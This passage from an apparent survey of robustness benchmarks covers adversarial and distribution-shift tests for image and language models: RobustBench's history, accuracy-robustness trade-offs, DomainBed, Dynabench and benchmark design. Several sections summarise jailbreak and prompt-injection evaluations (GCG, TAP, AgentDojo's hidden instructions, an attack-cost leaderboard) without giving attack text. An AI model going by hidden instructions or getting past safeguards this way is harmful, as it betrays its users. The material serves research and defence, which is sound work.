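Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to computer-made damage, and −0.05 with effective robustness to deliberate attacks. A method can therefore work well against the changes it was designed for and have no effect on new photographs.

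There were exceptions. Models trained to resist attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness when scored on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNet-R's paintings and toys, one model trained against attacks had 22.7 points of effective robustness and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

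These results show that robustness can differ from accuracy. Still, on most natural shifts known in 2020, improving ordinary accuracy was a more dependable way to raise accuracy on shifted data than using a method designed for robustness.

### Opposite correlations in *Safetywashing*

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI safety benchmarks, including those for robustness, measure anything beyond general capability. They measured capability by a combined score on 12 ordinary benchmarks for language models and by ImageNet accuracy for image models. They then correlated each safety benchmark's ranking of models with the capability ranking, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

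| Robustness test | What the models face | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Edited questions from GLUE | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger edits to words | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found with gradients | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
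| TAP | Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8% |

ImageNet-A and the gradient attack both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but their correlations with accuracy are almost opposite. ImageNet-A is a fixed set of unaltered photographs, whereas the gradient attack searches for a new weakness in each model. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

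The −41.8% comes from 63 image models that had all been through adversarial training. Among these, the more accurate models tended to be less robust. The figure does not apply to ordinary image models, which usually have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks at any level of accuracy.

The jailbreak figures are weaker evidence of a negative relation. They come from 26 chat models, so the correlation of −30% has a margin of error of roughly 40 points, and the true correlation could easily be zero. A model's resistance to jailbreaks also probably depends on how its developer trained it to refuse requests. The figures do suggest that greater capability alone did not protect the chat models of 2024 from jailbreaks.

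### Does resistance to attack cost accuracy?

The negative correlation among image models fits an older idea, that a classifier must give up some ordinary accuracy to resist attacks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for one artificial kind of data. Each item has one strong clue, which points to the right answer 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each barely better than chance, which together are right more than 99% of the time. With tiny changes, an attacker can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one.

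The trade-off follows in three steps:

1. The strong clue is wrong for 5% of items. A model with 99% accuracy can get only 1% of items wrong, so when the clues conflict, it must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time.
2. For the 95% of items where the strong clue is right, the opponent reverses the weak clues. This creates a conflict that looks just like the ones in step 1.
3. The model again follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time and gets those items wrong. It can be right on at most 20% of the 95%, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

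In general, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the model's ordinary error rate is *e*, robust accuracy is at most *e* × *p*/(1 − *p*). In this example, a model that used only the strong clue would score 95% with or without the attack, but gaining the last few points of ordinary accuracy means losing almost all of the robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images. Adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when training data was scarce, but lowered it with the full datasets. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) also cites a comparison of 18 ImageNet designs in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable to attack.

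*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error under attack into items the model gets wrong even without an attack and items it gets right until an attacker changes them. The paper's training method, TRADES, makes the trade-off adjustable through a setting that controls how much weight the second kind of error receives.

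The main critics are Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the distance between pictures with different labels in four image datasets. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy pictures, the distances were at least three times the usual attack limit. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures with different labels differ by at least 54 in at least one pixel value, and the attacker can change each value by at most 8.

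Yang and colleagues prove that when categories are this far apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It assigns each picture to the nearest category, and the attacker cannot move a picture far enough to make another category nearer. The categories in the 2018 proof's artificial data overlap, so there is no such gap between them.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one. To use the rule on new pictures, a developer would need to know the full extent of each category, which no training set provides. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, existing methods still reduced accuracy on most of the data.

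| Dataset | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 90.3% | 82.3% |

The robust models lost no ordinary accuracy on digits but lost ten points on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet covers only some of ImageNet's categories, and its rows use a much smaller attack limit than the CIFAR-10 rows. All the attacks were fairly short gradient searches, so a stronger attack might lower the numbers in the last column.

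Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods, because the robust models did far better on their training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. On photographs of house numbers, adversarial training alone lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. Another robust training method, combined with dropout, lowered it by about 1.5 points and resisted the attack equally well. On CIFAR-10, robust training with dropout still lowered accuracy by seven to nine points.

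Both sides therefore agree that making models more robust to attack has usually reduced their accuracy somewhat, but they disagree about whether it must. The 2018 paper accepts that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for real images, but argues that current models may get part of their accuracy from weak clues. The question remains open for language models, although *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off as a fundamental limit.

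### Which changes accuracy predicts

For agents, greater capability seems to improve robustness, but unevenly. Xu and colleagues found only a weak link between the two, which was not statistically significant with ten models. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), which injects failures into agents' tasks, performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task. Two models that completed 89–91% of telecom tasks under normal conditions lost 20 to 21 points.

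*CAVEAT* (2026) gives more encouraging results for agents in an online shop that steers them away from the best purchase. With little time to reason, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90.0%. Even so, agents' resistance to steering lagged behind their ability to make the same decisions without it.

How far ordinary accuracy can stand in for a robustness test depends on the kind of change.

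| Kind of change | Does ordinary accuracy predict the result? |
|---|---|
| New images collected much like the old ones | Yes, almost exactly, though accuracy still drops |
| New styles, such as paintings | Partly; varied training data can matter more |
| New hospitals or misleading backgrounds | Often not, and the relation sometimes reverses |
| Computer-made damage | It varies: very well for fog, poorly for random noise |
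| Mild edits to easy questions | Yes across tasks, less reliably between models |
| Faults and misleading information in agents' tasks | Weakly |
| Deliberate attacks | No; among adversarially trained image models, higher accuracy goes with lower robustness |

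## Have robustness benchmarks driven progress so far?

Scores on the main robustness benchmarks have risen substantially since 2018. Larger models and training sets have raised scores on almost every test, so the rise alone doesn't show that the benchmarks contributed to it. A benchmark deserves more credit for a gain if researchers designed the method to do well on it than if developers built the model for other purposes. The gain is also worth more if it carries over to kinds of change that the benchmark doesn't test.

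### ImageNet-C: augmentation, then scale

ImageNet-C, the set of artificially damaged photographs, uses the mean corruption error (mCE). Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019. The first large improvement came from augmentation, which alters the training pictures so that a network learns from more varied examples. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes DeepAugment, which uses neural networks to alter pictures far more drastically than the usual cropping or rotating. Together with an earlier method, AugMix, it lowered the mCE by more than 23 points, to below 54.

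ImageNet-C probably deserves some credit for this gain, since DeepAugment's designers wanted to improve robustness and used this benchmark as one test of their method. The same combination also lowered the error on ImageNet-R's paintings and toys by more than ten points, so its benefits extended beyond blur and noise. But Basart reports that augmentation "hardly helps" on another new test set.

The later gains came mainly from general-purpose models. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter network that learned from images without labels or captions. Its developers trained a simple classifier on top of it, using ordinary ImageNet photographs, and compared the result with other recent models.

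| Model | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-R accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 85.2% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81.1% | 66.4% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 92.2% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 91.1% | 79.0% |

The improvement since 2019 is large whether DINOv3's 19.6 is an mCE, the usual score for this test, or a plain error rate. If it is an mCE, DINOv3 makes about a fifth as many mistakes as AlexNet. If it is a plain error rate, the mCE would be higher, but no more than about 45, because AlexNet gets 43.5% of even the undamaged pictures wrong.

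DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 in every column, which suggests a better model overall rather than one designed for ImageNet-C. However, the five models' accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't fully explain their accuracy on damaged ones, since they are within two points of each other on the former but differ by more than 13 on the latter.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) estimated how much scale contributes to robustness. They tested 36 models on six groups of image changes, including ImageNet-C's damage, ImageNet-R's styles, and patterns laid over the picture, and measured how often a change turned a right answer into a wrong one. This failure rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by about 13 for each tenfold increase in model size.

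On the fitted line for data, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures lowers the failure rate only from about 36% to 23%. Even this drop may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more pictures also tended to be larger. The selection of pictures seems to matter too. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, and the SigLIP models that came close had trained on roughly 155 times as many pictures.

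Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on images covered by geometric patterns. The model learned to handle patterns of a different shape but not new colours. Robots trained for LIBERO-Plus showed a similar limit.

### RobustBench: from 47% to 75%

Ordinary progress in image recognition has barely improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the standard test of resistance to tiny pixel changes. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a conventional network that correctly classifies 94.8% of ordinary test images but 0% under attack. Any score well above zero therefore comes from work specifically on robustness.

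The history below combines scores from Croce and colleagues, RobustBench's software page and later papers. All are for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The 2018 figure comes from attacks older than AutoAttack, so it is only roughly comparable to the others.

| Date | Robust accuracy of a leading model | What its designers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.5% | Added pictures from outside CIFAR-10 |
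| October 2020 | 65.9% | Used a large network and extra pictures |
| March 2021 | 66.6% | Improved the augmentation |
| 2023 | 70.7%, then 71.1% | Used better synthetic pictures, then a modified network |
| April 2024 | 73.7% | Used more synthetic pictures and more computing |
| June 2024 | 75.3% | Modified the 73.7% network after training |
| July 2026 | 75.3% | No new record |

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are too few for adversarial training, so researchers make more with an image generator. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million different synthetic pictures to set the record of April 2024. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack also needs about nine times as much compute for each training step as standard training.

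The rise from 70.7% to 75.3% came in three steps. Bartoldson and colleagues first gained 0.9 points by training a network less than a third of the size of the previous record-holder on more images, without using more compute. They gained another 2.1 points with a larger network and more compute. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added the last 1.6 points by changing how the finished 73.7% network processes images, without retraining it.

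The method first measures the average value of each internal signal over the training set. The modified network then replaces any signal close to its average with that average and leaves other signals unchanged. This removes small variations that contribute little to ordinary accuracy but that an attacker can exploit. It also removes the gradient wherever a signal has been replaced, so part of the gain in robustness could come from making the attacker's search harder. Attacks designed for this method would be the best check.

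RobustBench seems to have influenced this work directly. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the training recipe of a leading entry, and Amini and colleagues applied their method to the leaderboard's top networks. Researchers can also download trained networks from RobustBench, so a new team can start from a strong one.

But the leaderboard opened only in 2020, and by October of that year robust accuracy had already reached 65.9%. Before it opened, researchers were using the same images and the same limit on pixel changes. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) credits such fixed limits with making attacks and defences easy to compare, after a period when new defences often failed soon after publication. The shared test conditions may therefore have contributed more to progress than the public ranking.

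The gains carry over to similar attacks, but much less well to other kinds of change. The modification after training also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 42.7% to 44.8%, and on ImageNet, from 59.6% to 62.1%. But one adversarially trained network in Basart's ImageNet-C results did worse than AlexNet on pictures with altered contrast. Taori and colleagues had also found that resistance to attack hardly predicted accuracy on newly collected photographs.

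Robust networks have also become more accurate on ordinary images. According to *VanillaBench*, those published in 2019 averaged 87.0% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and those published in 2024 averaged 91.4%. The current record-holder gets 93.6%, while the best conventional network gets 99.5%. The gap is much wider on CIFAR-100, where the most robust network gets 75.1% and the best conventional one gets 96.1%.

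### Why has the record stood since 2024?

The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The problem may have become too hard or too expensive, or researchers may have moved on to other work.

At least one later attempt came close with much less training computation. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each picture and then smooths it with a filter that keeps edges sharp. The network scored 74.3% on AutoAttack with about 35% of the training computation of the 73.7% network. Against a stronger attack that averages over the random noise, it scored 73.0%. RobustBench's rules exclude randomised defences, so this result could not count as a record even if it were higher.

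Stalder and colleagues suspect that their filter hides some of the gradient, at least when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. They wrote an attack to get around this, and the filter and noise still improved robustness against it. Their network was 90.1% accurate on unaltered pictures, more than three points below the record-holder.

Bartoldson and colleagues expected progress to slow down. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted the results to a formula for the network's loss, a measure of its error:

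loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but *E* does not. *B* and *E* also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. Even with perfectly realistic pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Getting close to that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, up to a billion times as many as the April 2024 record required. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Extrapolating that far is risky, and a better training method would change the estimate, but it suggests that the approach behind the recent gains cannot go much further with a practical amount of computation.

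### People also misread some of the pictures

To find out why the curve flattens, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. The network had misclassified about a quarter of these even before the attack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions, and the researchers got about 64% right on average. If people classified every other test image correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

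The attack had sometimes made a picture ambiguous or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. The researchers judged 727 pictures, about 7% of the test set, to be invalid. Researchers had chosen the limit of 8/255 to keep the correct label the same, but for these pictures the label apparently changed or became unclear. Without them, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

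The attack searched for changes that would fool the network, so this estimate does not measure robust accuracy for people. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often. The sample of three research team members is also very small and unusual. Still, the result means that to get a perfect RobustBench score, a network would have to give the official label even when people no longer see the object.

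Salvatore and colleagues found evidence that the higher scores reflect a real change in how networks respond to images. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. After repeating this many times, they measured how many independent ways the resulting images varied, which for CIFAR-10 images can be at most 3,072.

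The figure was about 3,060 for the conventional network, whose images looked like noise. It was about 250 for the most robust networks, and a few of their images were recognisable horses, dogs or deer. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower figures, although nobody had trained them for this. The figure for real photographs of one category is only about 10. This comparison is uneven because the networks' images began as noise, but by this measure even the best networks remain far from human perception.

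### DomainBed: ordinary training was hard to beat

By 2020 researchers had proposed many special training methods for domain generalisation (handling data from a new source), but had tested them with different datasets, networks and procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare them fairly. It contained seven datasets and nine methods, including ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training examples.

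When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched or beat the best published results on every dataset. They also point out that choosing among versions of a model is hard in this setting. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic program usually has no labelled scans of its own to help the developer choose. If a researcher picks the best version using test data from the new hospital, the reported accuracy will be higher than a real buyer could expect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing a version.

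In the first results on WILDS, too, no special method clearly beat ordinary training on the image datasets. On the tumour images, ordinary training had the best score at the new hospital in 2020, averaging 70.3%, and some of the models that Miller and colleagues tested in 2021 reached about 95%. But a developer with data from only the original hospitals could not have used accuracy to identify those models.

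By 2024 attention had shifted to models pretrained on huge datasets, the subject of *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). Higher scores from these models are harder to interpret because, as with CLIP, a model may already have trained on pictures in the style that is meant to be new in the test.

DomainBed's main contribution was to show that much of the apparent progress had come from weak comparisons. It also gave later researchers a stronger baseline to beat.

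### Language models lack a comparable record

Tracking progress over the years, as RobustBench does, requires keeping the test and the limits on the attacker the same. Jailbreak tests rarely do either, and small technical details can change their results a great deal. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* describes an automated attack on Llama 2 that succeeded 91% of the time when the software handled blank spaces correctly, but only 63% when it did not. A team that unknowingly used the faulty version could report a 28-point improvement in safety without changing the model.

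*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* argued in early 2025 that models might have become better at resisting typical attacks but had barely improved against the strongest ones, and that most could still be made to produce harmful answers. It also acknowledged that poor evaluation might be hiding progress.

The paper also suggests that work on images was easier to track because researchers limited attacks to tiny pixel changes, a simplified problem that was still hard enough to drive research. Researchers could set similar artificial limits for language models, such as allowing an attacker to add only a fixed number of words. Most have preferred to study attackers who can write anything, which is more realistic but makes results from different years harder to compare.

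Resistance to manipulation can improve without a benchmark guiding development. In CAVEAT's simulated online shop, which steers agents away from the best purchase, GPT-5.6-Sol did far better than GPT-5. Both models predated the study, so its results could not have guided their development.

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, could provide a better record if developers reported results from the same external test each time, such as whether an agent ignores instructions hidden in a web page. Developers would also have to report how many attempts the attacker had. Even a steady improvement could mean only that they had trained their models on the known attacks, so they would need to test each new model against new attacks as well.

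### How much credit do the benchmarks deserve?

| Benchmark | Change in results | Main cause | Did it carry over to other changes? | Benchmark's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 2019–2021 | mCE from 76.7 to below 54 | Augmentation | Partly: it helped with paintings and toys but hardly on another test | Probably important |
| ImageNet-C since 2021 | Error score of 19.6 by 2025 | Larger general-purpose models | Yes, to several image tests | Mostly measured the gain |
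| RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 59.5% in 2019, 75.3% in 2024, no gain by July 2026 | Adversarial training, synthetic pictures, computing | To similar attacks, but little to natural shifts | Important, though the shared problem came first |
| DomainBed | Ordinary training matched special methods in 2020 | Careful comparison | Similar result on WILDS images | Corrected earlier claims |
| WILDS | No special method clearly better on images in 2020 | No clear gain from special methods | Results varied by dataset | Exposed failures on real data |
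| Jailbreak tests | No comparable long-term scores | Unclear | Often not to new attacks | Hard to judge |

The case for a benchmark having driven progress is strongest for RobustBench, because conventional networks score zero on its main test however accurate they become. Researchers had to develop methods specifically for this problem, and they could build on each other's entries. That specificity also limited the gains, since a network can become much more resistant to tiny pixel changes and still do poorly on images from a new hospital. The broadest improvements came from DINOv3 and other general-purpose models, for which robustness tests were one check among many.

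## Could robustness benchmarks do for robustness what ImageNet and GLUE did for accuracy?

RobustBench is the closest thing to an ImageNet for robustness, but it covers the narrow problem of resistance to tiny pixel changes. New methods spread quickly through ImageNet and GLUE because each benchmark had a stable score that was easy to calculate, and because methods that raised the score also helped elsewhere. Both are harder to achieve in a benchmark for robustness in general.

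### A target for researchers and a warning for buyers

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues call for benchmarks that push systems until they fail. They argue that collecting more ordinary data does not prepare a system for rare events. As of 2021, petabytes of driving data had not made self-driving systems robust to cases such as a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The benchmarks they want would include simulated events and changes that even people find hard.

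In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that benchmark scores steer research, so anyone who wants the field to take up a neglected problem has to find a way to score progress on it. Hendrycks also led the work on ImageNet-C, so this is partly the view of someone who designs benchmarks.

A public score could also help buyers, who cannot tell from a success rate how a system copes with changed conditions. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking of four leading language models, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat each model's safeguards. The safeguards held on two models and were defeated for under $300 on each of the other two. Buyers can understand a price without knowing statistics, but the estimate could fall at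 any time if someone finds a cheaper attack.

Regulators could use such results too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect regulators to set higher and more practical standards if researchers have already developed solutions, and a shared test would help show which solutions work. But Stanford HAI warns that benchmarks inflate confidence in a model's robustness if they cannot expose shortcuts.

### The SafeBench prizes

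Between March 2024 and February 2025, the Center for AI Safety accepted entries for SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks in four categories, including robustness. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided $250,000 in prizes. The competition attracted nearly one hundred entries, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

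At least two of the eight winners test robustness to attack. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and more than 600 security tests for agents that work with untrusted data, such as a message containing hidden instructions. JailBreakV uses 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 images to test whether jailbreaks written for text also work on models that accept images.

When the Center announced the results, Anthropic and government institutes in the United States and Britain had already used one of the winners, Cybench, but it measures hacking skill rather than robustness. SafeBench paid people to create benchmarks but not to improve scores on them, so its outcome is not evidence that the benchmarks made any model more robust.

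### Why robustness is hard to fit into one fixed test

Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that a benchmark have at least a few thousand test items, a single overall score and no need for human graders. They also advise against updating it often. One serious weakness can keep researchers from using an otherwise good benchmark. For example, if a benchmark needed six features and each had an independent 80% chance of being good enough, all six would be good enough only 26% of the time.

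A single score is a problem because results for one kind of change often don't predict results for another. An average over blur, rewording and deliberate attacks needs weights, and researchers have not agreed on any. A benchmark can avoid this by testing one kind of change, as RobustBench does. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help research, but they warn against focusing too heavily on any one, giving as an example the limit on pixel changes that RobustBench uses.

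Keeping a test the same makes scores comparable from year to year, but it also gives developers time to train for it. The LAION-C experiments showed how much such training can raise a score. Deliberate attacks are even harder to include in a fixed test, because a skilled attacker would adapt the attack to each new defence, and nobody can publish that attack in advance.

Robustness tests also need many more runs. A full LIBERO-RIG test, for example, takes about 55 times as many episodes as a test under normal conditions. The extra runs matter little for a small image classifier, but they can be expensive for an agent that needs many minutes and thousands of tokens for each attempt.

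Developers may also gain little from publishing the results. Suppose one company reports 90% on ordinary tasks and 60% on changed ones, while its rival reports only the 90%. The first company may look worse because it gave buyers more information. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies have some incentive to make systems partly robust, but little incentive to prepare for rare events outside their experience. They also warn that competition can lead companies to cut corners on safety, citing Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

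### Secret items and secret kinds of change

Organisers can keep test items secret so that developers cannot train on them. The private GSM1k problems, for example, showed that some mathematics scores were inflated. Secrecy is difficult when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions to the developer. NIST's 2026 programme avoids this by having developers submit their models. Secret items are also harder for outsiders to check for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

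Even if the test items are secret, developers can prepare for a known kind of change. If they know that a test will contain blurred photographs, they can blur their own training pictures. A test of unfamiliar conditions therefore has to keep the kind of change secret too.

Robotics provides some evidence that it matters whether a test includes changes withheld from training. In LIBERO-RIG, extra training helped little with unfamiliar changes, so a test limited to familiar ones would have exaggerated its benefit. Scores on withheld changes can still rise, as E0.5's results on LIBERO-Plus show.

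LIBERO-Plus is public, so such results depend on developers choosing not to train on it. An organiser could keep the kinds of change secret, but then buyers would not know what the score covered. Publishing the changes after each contest would solve that problem, but the organiser would need new ones for the next contest.

### Generated tests

Software can easily generate new test items. GSM-Symbolic's templates produce new arithmetic questions, and a simulator can turn a camera by any angle. Testers can also make the perturbations more severe as systems improve, which delays saturation.

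Hendrycks and Woodside object that generated tests are less varied than they seem. A program that puts a new number into each question varies the questions in only one way, however many it produces, while handwritten problems differ in structure as well as in numbers. Długosz and colleagues make a similar criticism, on statistical grounds, of GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates.

A developer with the generator can also use it to make unlimited training data. Generated tests are therefore most useful for finding the level at which a particular change makes a system fail, and less useful for finding kinds of failure the designer did not think of.

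### Dynabench and human-written failures

People can supply the missing variety by looking for new failures themselves. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a web platform on which they do this in rounds:

1. A person writes an item that is meant to make the current model fail, and sees the model's answer at once.
2. Other people check that the item has the right label.
3. Researchers use the items to test models and to train better ones.
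4. A stronger model replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

The platform's main measure is the validated model error rate, the number of confirmed failures divided by the number of items people wrote. The first results covered four tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Items | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
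| Positive, negative or neutral text | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

These rates do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the writers were trying to cause failures. The rates also depend on the writers' skill. If the rate stays the same for several rounds, the models may have stopped improving, or the writers may have improved as fast as the models.

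On hate speech, the error rate fell over the four rounds. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so the improvement extended beyond Dynabench's own items. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected the first three rounds of items for the inference task, and training on them also produced record scores on older inference tests.

Scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. Kiela and colleagues suggest testing each new model on every earlier round and on good fixed tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. The method is also expensive. An item in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two earlier inference datasets, and the cost rises as models become harder to fool. A later tool, *Dynatask* (2022), makes it easier to create such tasks and revise them when models do too well.

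### Does training on these failures help?

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They had 741 online workers write questions about passages from Wikipedia. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote questions without a model. The researchers then trained several networks on equal numbers of questions from each group.

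Networks trained on the questions meant to fool models usually did better on other tests that people had written for the same purpose. One network gained six to nine points on three such tests. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, these networks usually did worse than networks trained on ordinary questions. The gain in robustness was therefore mostly limited to similar attacks.

That experiment had only one round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of an inference task, and workers wrote 550 items per round for each method. For the first four rounds, ordinary items produced the most accurate model. After 20 rounds, a model trained on items written to fool a regularly updated model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary items.

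Experts wrote the test items without trying to fool a model, so this is better evidence of general improvement than another adversarial test would be. But the training and test items all concerned the same ten passages. The result shows that many rounds can cover a small subject more thoroughly, and it is unclear how many rounds a broad subject would need.

### Why progress over many rounds can stall

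Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied the limits of this process mathematically. They made assumptions that are more favourable than real conditions:

- A perfect classifier exists, so no item has a wrong or disputed label.
- In every round, developers build a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current collection of items.
- People find all of that model's mistakes on the real task, and the organisers mix these into the next collection.
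- The final system takes a majority vote among the models from all the rounds.

Suppose ε is 1% and the first collection represents the real task well. The first model then gets at most 1% of items wrong, and its mistakes make up half of the second collection. The second model can get at most 1% of that collection wrong, so it repeats at most 2% of the first model's mistakes. The two models therefore share mistakes on at most 0.02% of all items (2% of 1%). The same reasoning for the third model shows that a majority vote of all three is wrong on at most 0.11% of items. In general, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to about ε², apart from a constant factor.

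Further rounds may not help, because each earlier set of mistakes becomes a smaller part of the collection as it grows. If the collection consists of 100 equally weighted sets, a model can get one entire set wrong and still meet the 1% target, so it may lose what earlier rounds had gained. Shirali and colleagues prove that changing the weights cannot rule this out, and that the final error can still be at least ε²/8 however many rounds there are.

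A more complicated design guarantees a lower error, about ε³, but it can also stall at that level. The organisers run three rounds, combine the resulting models, and repeat the process twice more, using the combined models' mistakes each time, for nine rounds in total.

The proof shows only that a bad sequence of rounds can happen. To see what happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on an inference dataset. They kept only items that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. On average, the error levelled off above zero in both cases.

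Wrong labels make stalling more likely. If the share of randomly labelled items exceeds ε, these items can come to make up a substantial part of the collection, because no model can reliably get them right. Phang and colleagues saw a similar build-up of disputed items when they filtered tests by model failure.

The theory is about training on the new items, with error averaged over one fixed task. New rounds could still be useful for testing even when they no longer improve the models. Shirali and colleagues leave robustness for later work.

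### Contests with live attackers

A contest can use live attackers instead of a fixed test set. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed one in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles. The attacker may submit any picture that clearly shows one or the other, with no limit on pixel changes. The model may decline to answer on an adversarial picture, but it loses if it makes a single confident mistake. The first attackers to break a defence win a small prize, and the first defenders whose model survives 90 days win a large one.

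This design allows attacks to adapt to each defence, which a fixed file cannot do. It is a coarse measure of progress because a defence either survives or fails, so a researcher who makes attacks ten times harder may see no change in the result. Survival also depends on how many skilled attackers take part. An estimate of how much an attack costs gives a finer scale, but it also depends on the attackers' skill.

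### Legal demand from the EU AI Act

Law could give companies a reason to measure robustness even when doing so does not help sales. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or border control, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The article sets no numerical threshold, but under it the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies that specialise in them. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy and robustness its provider has tested.

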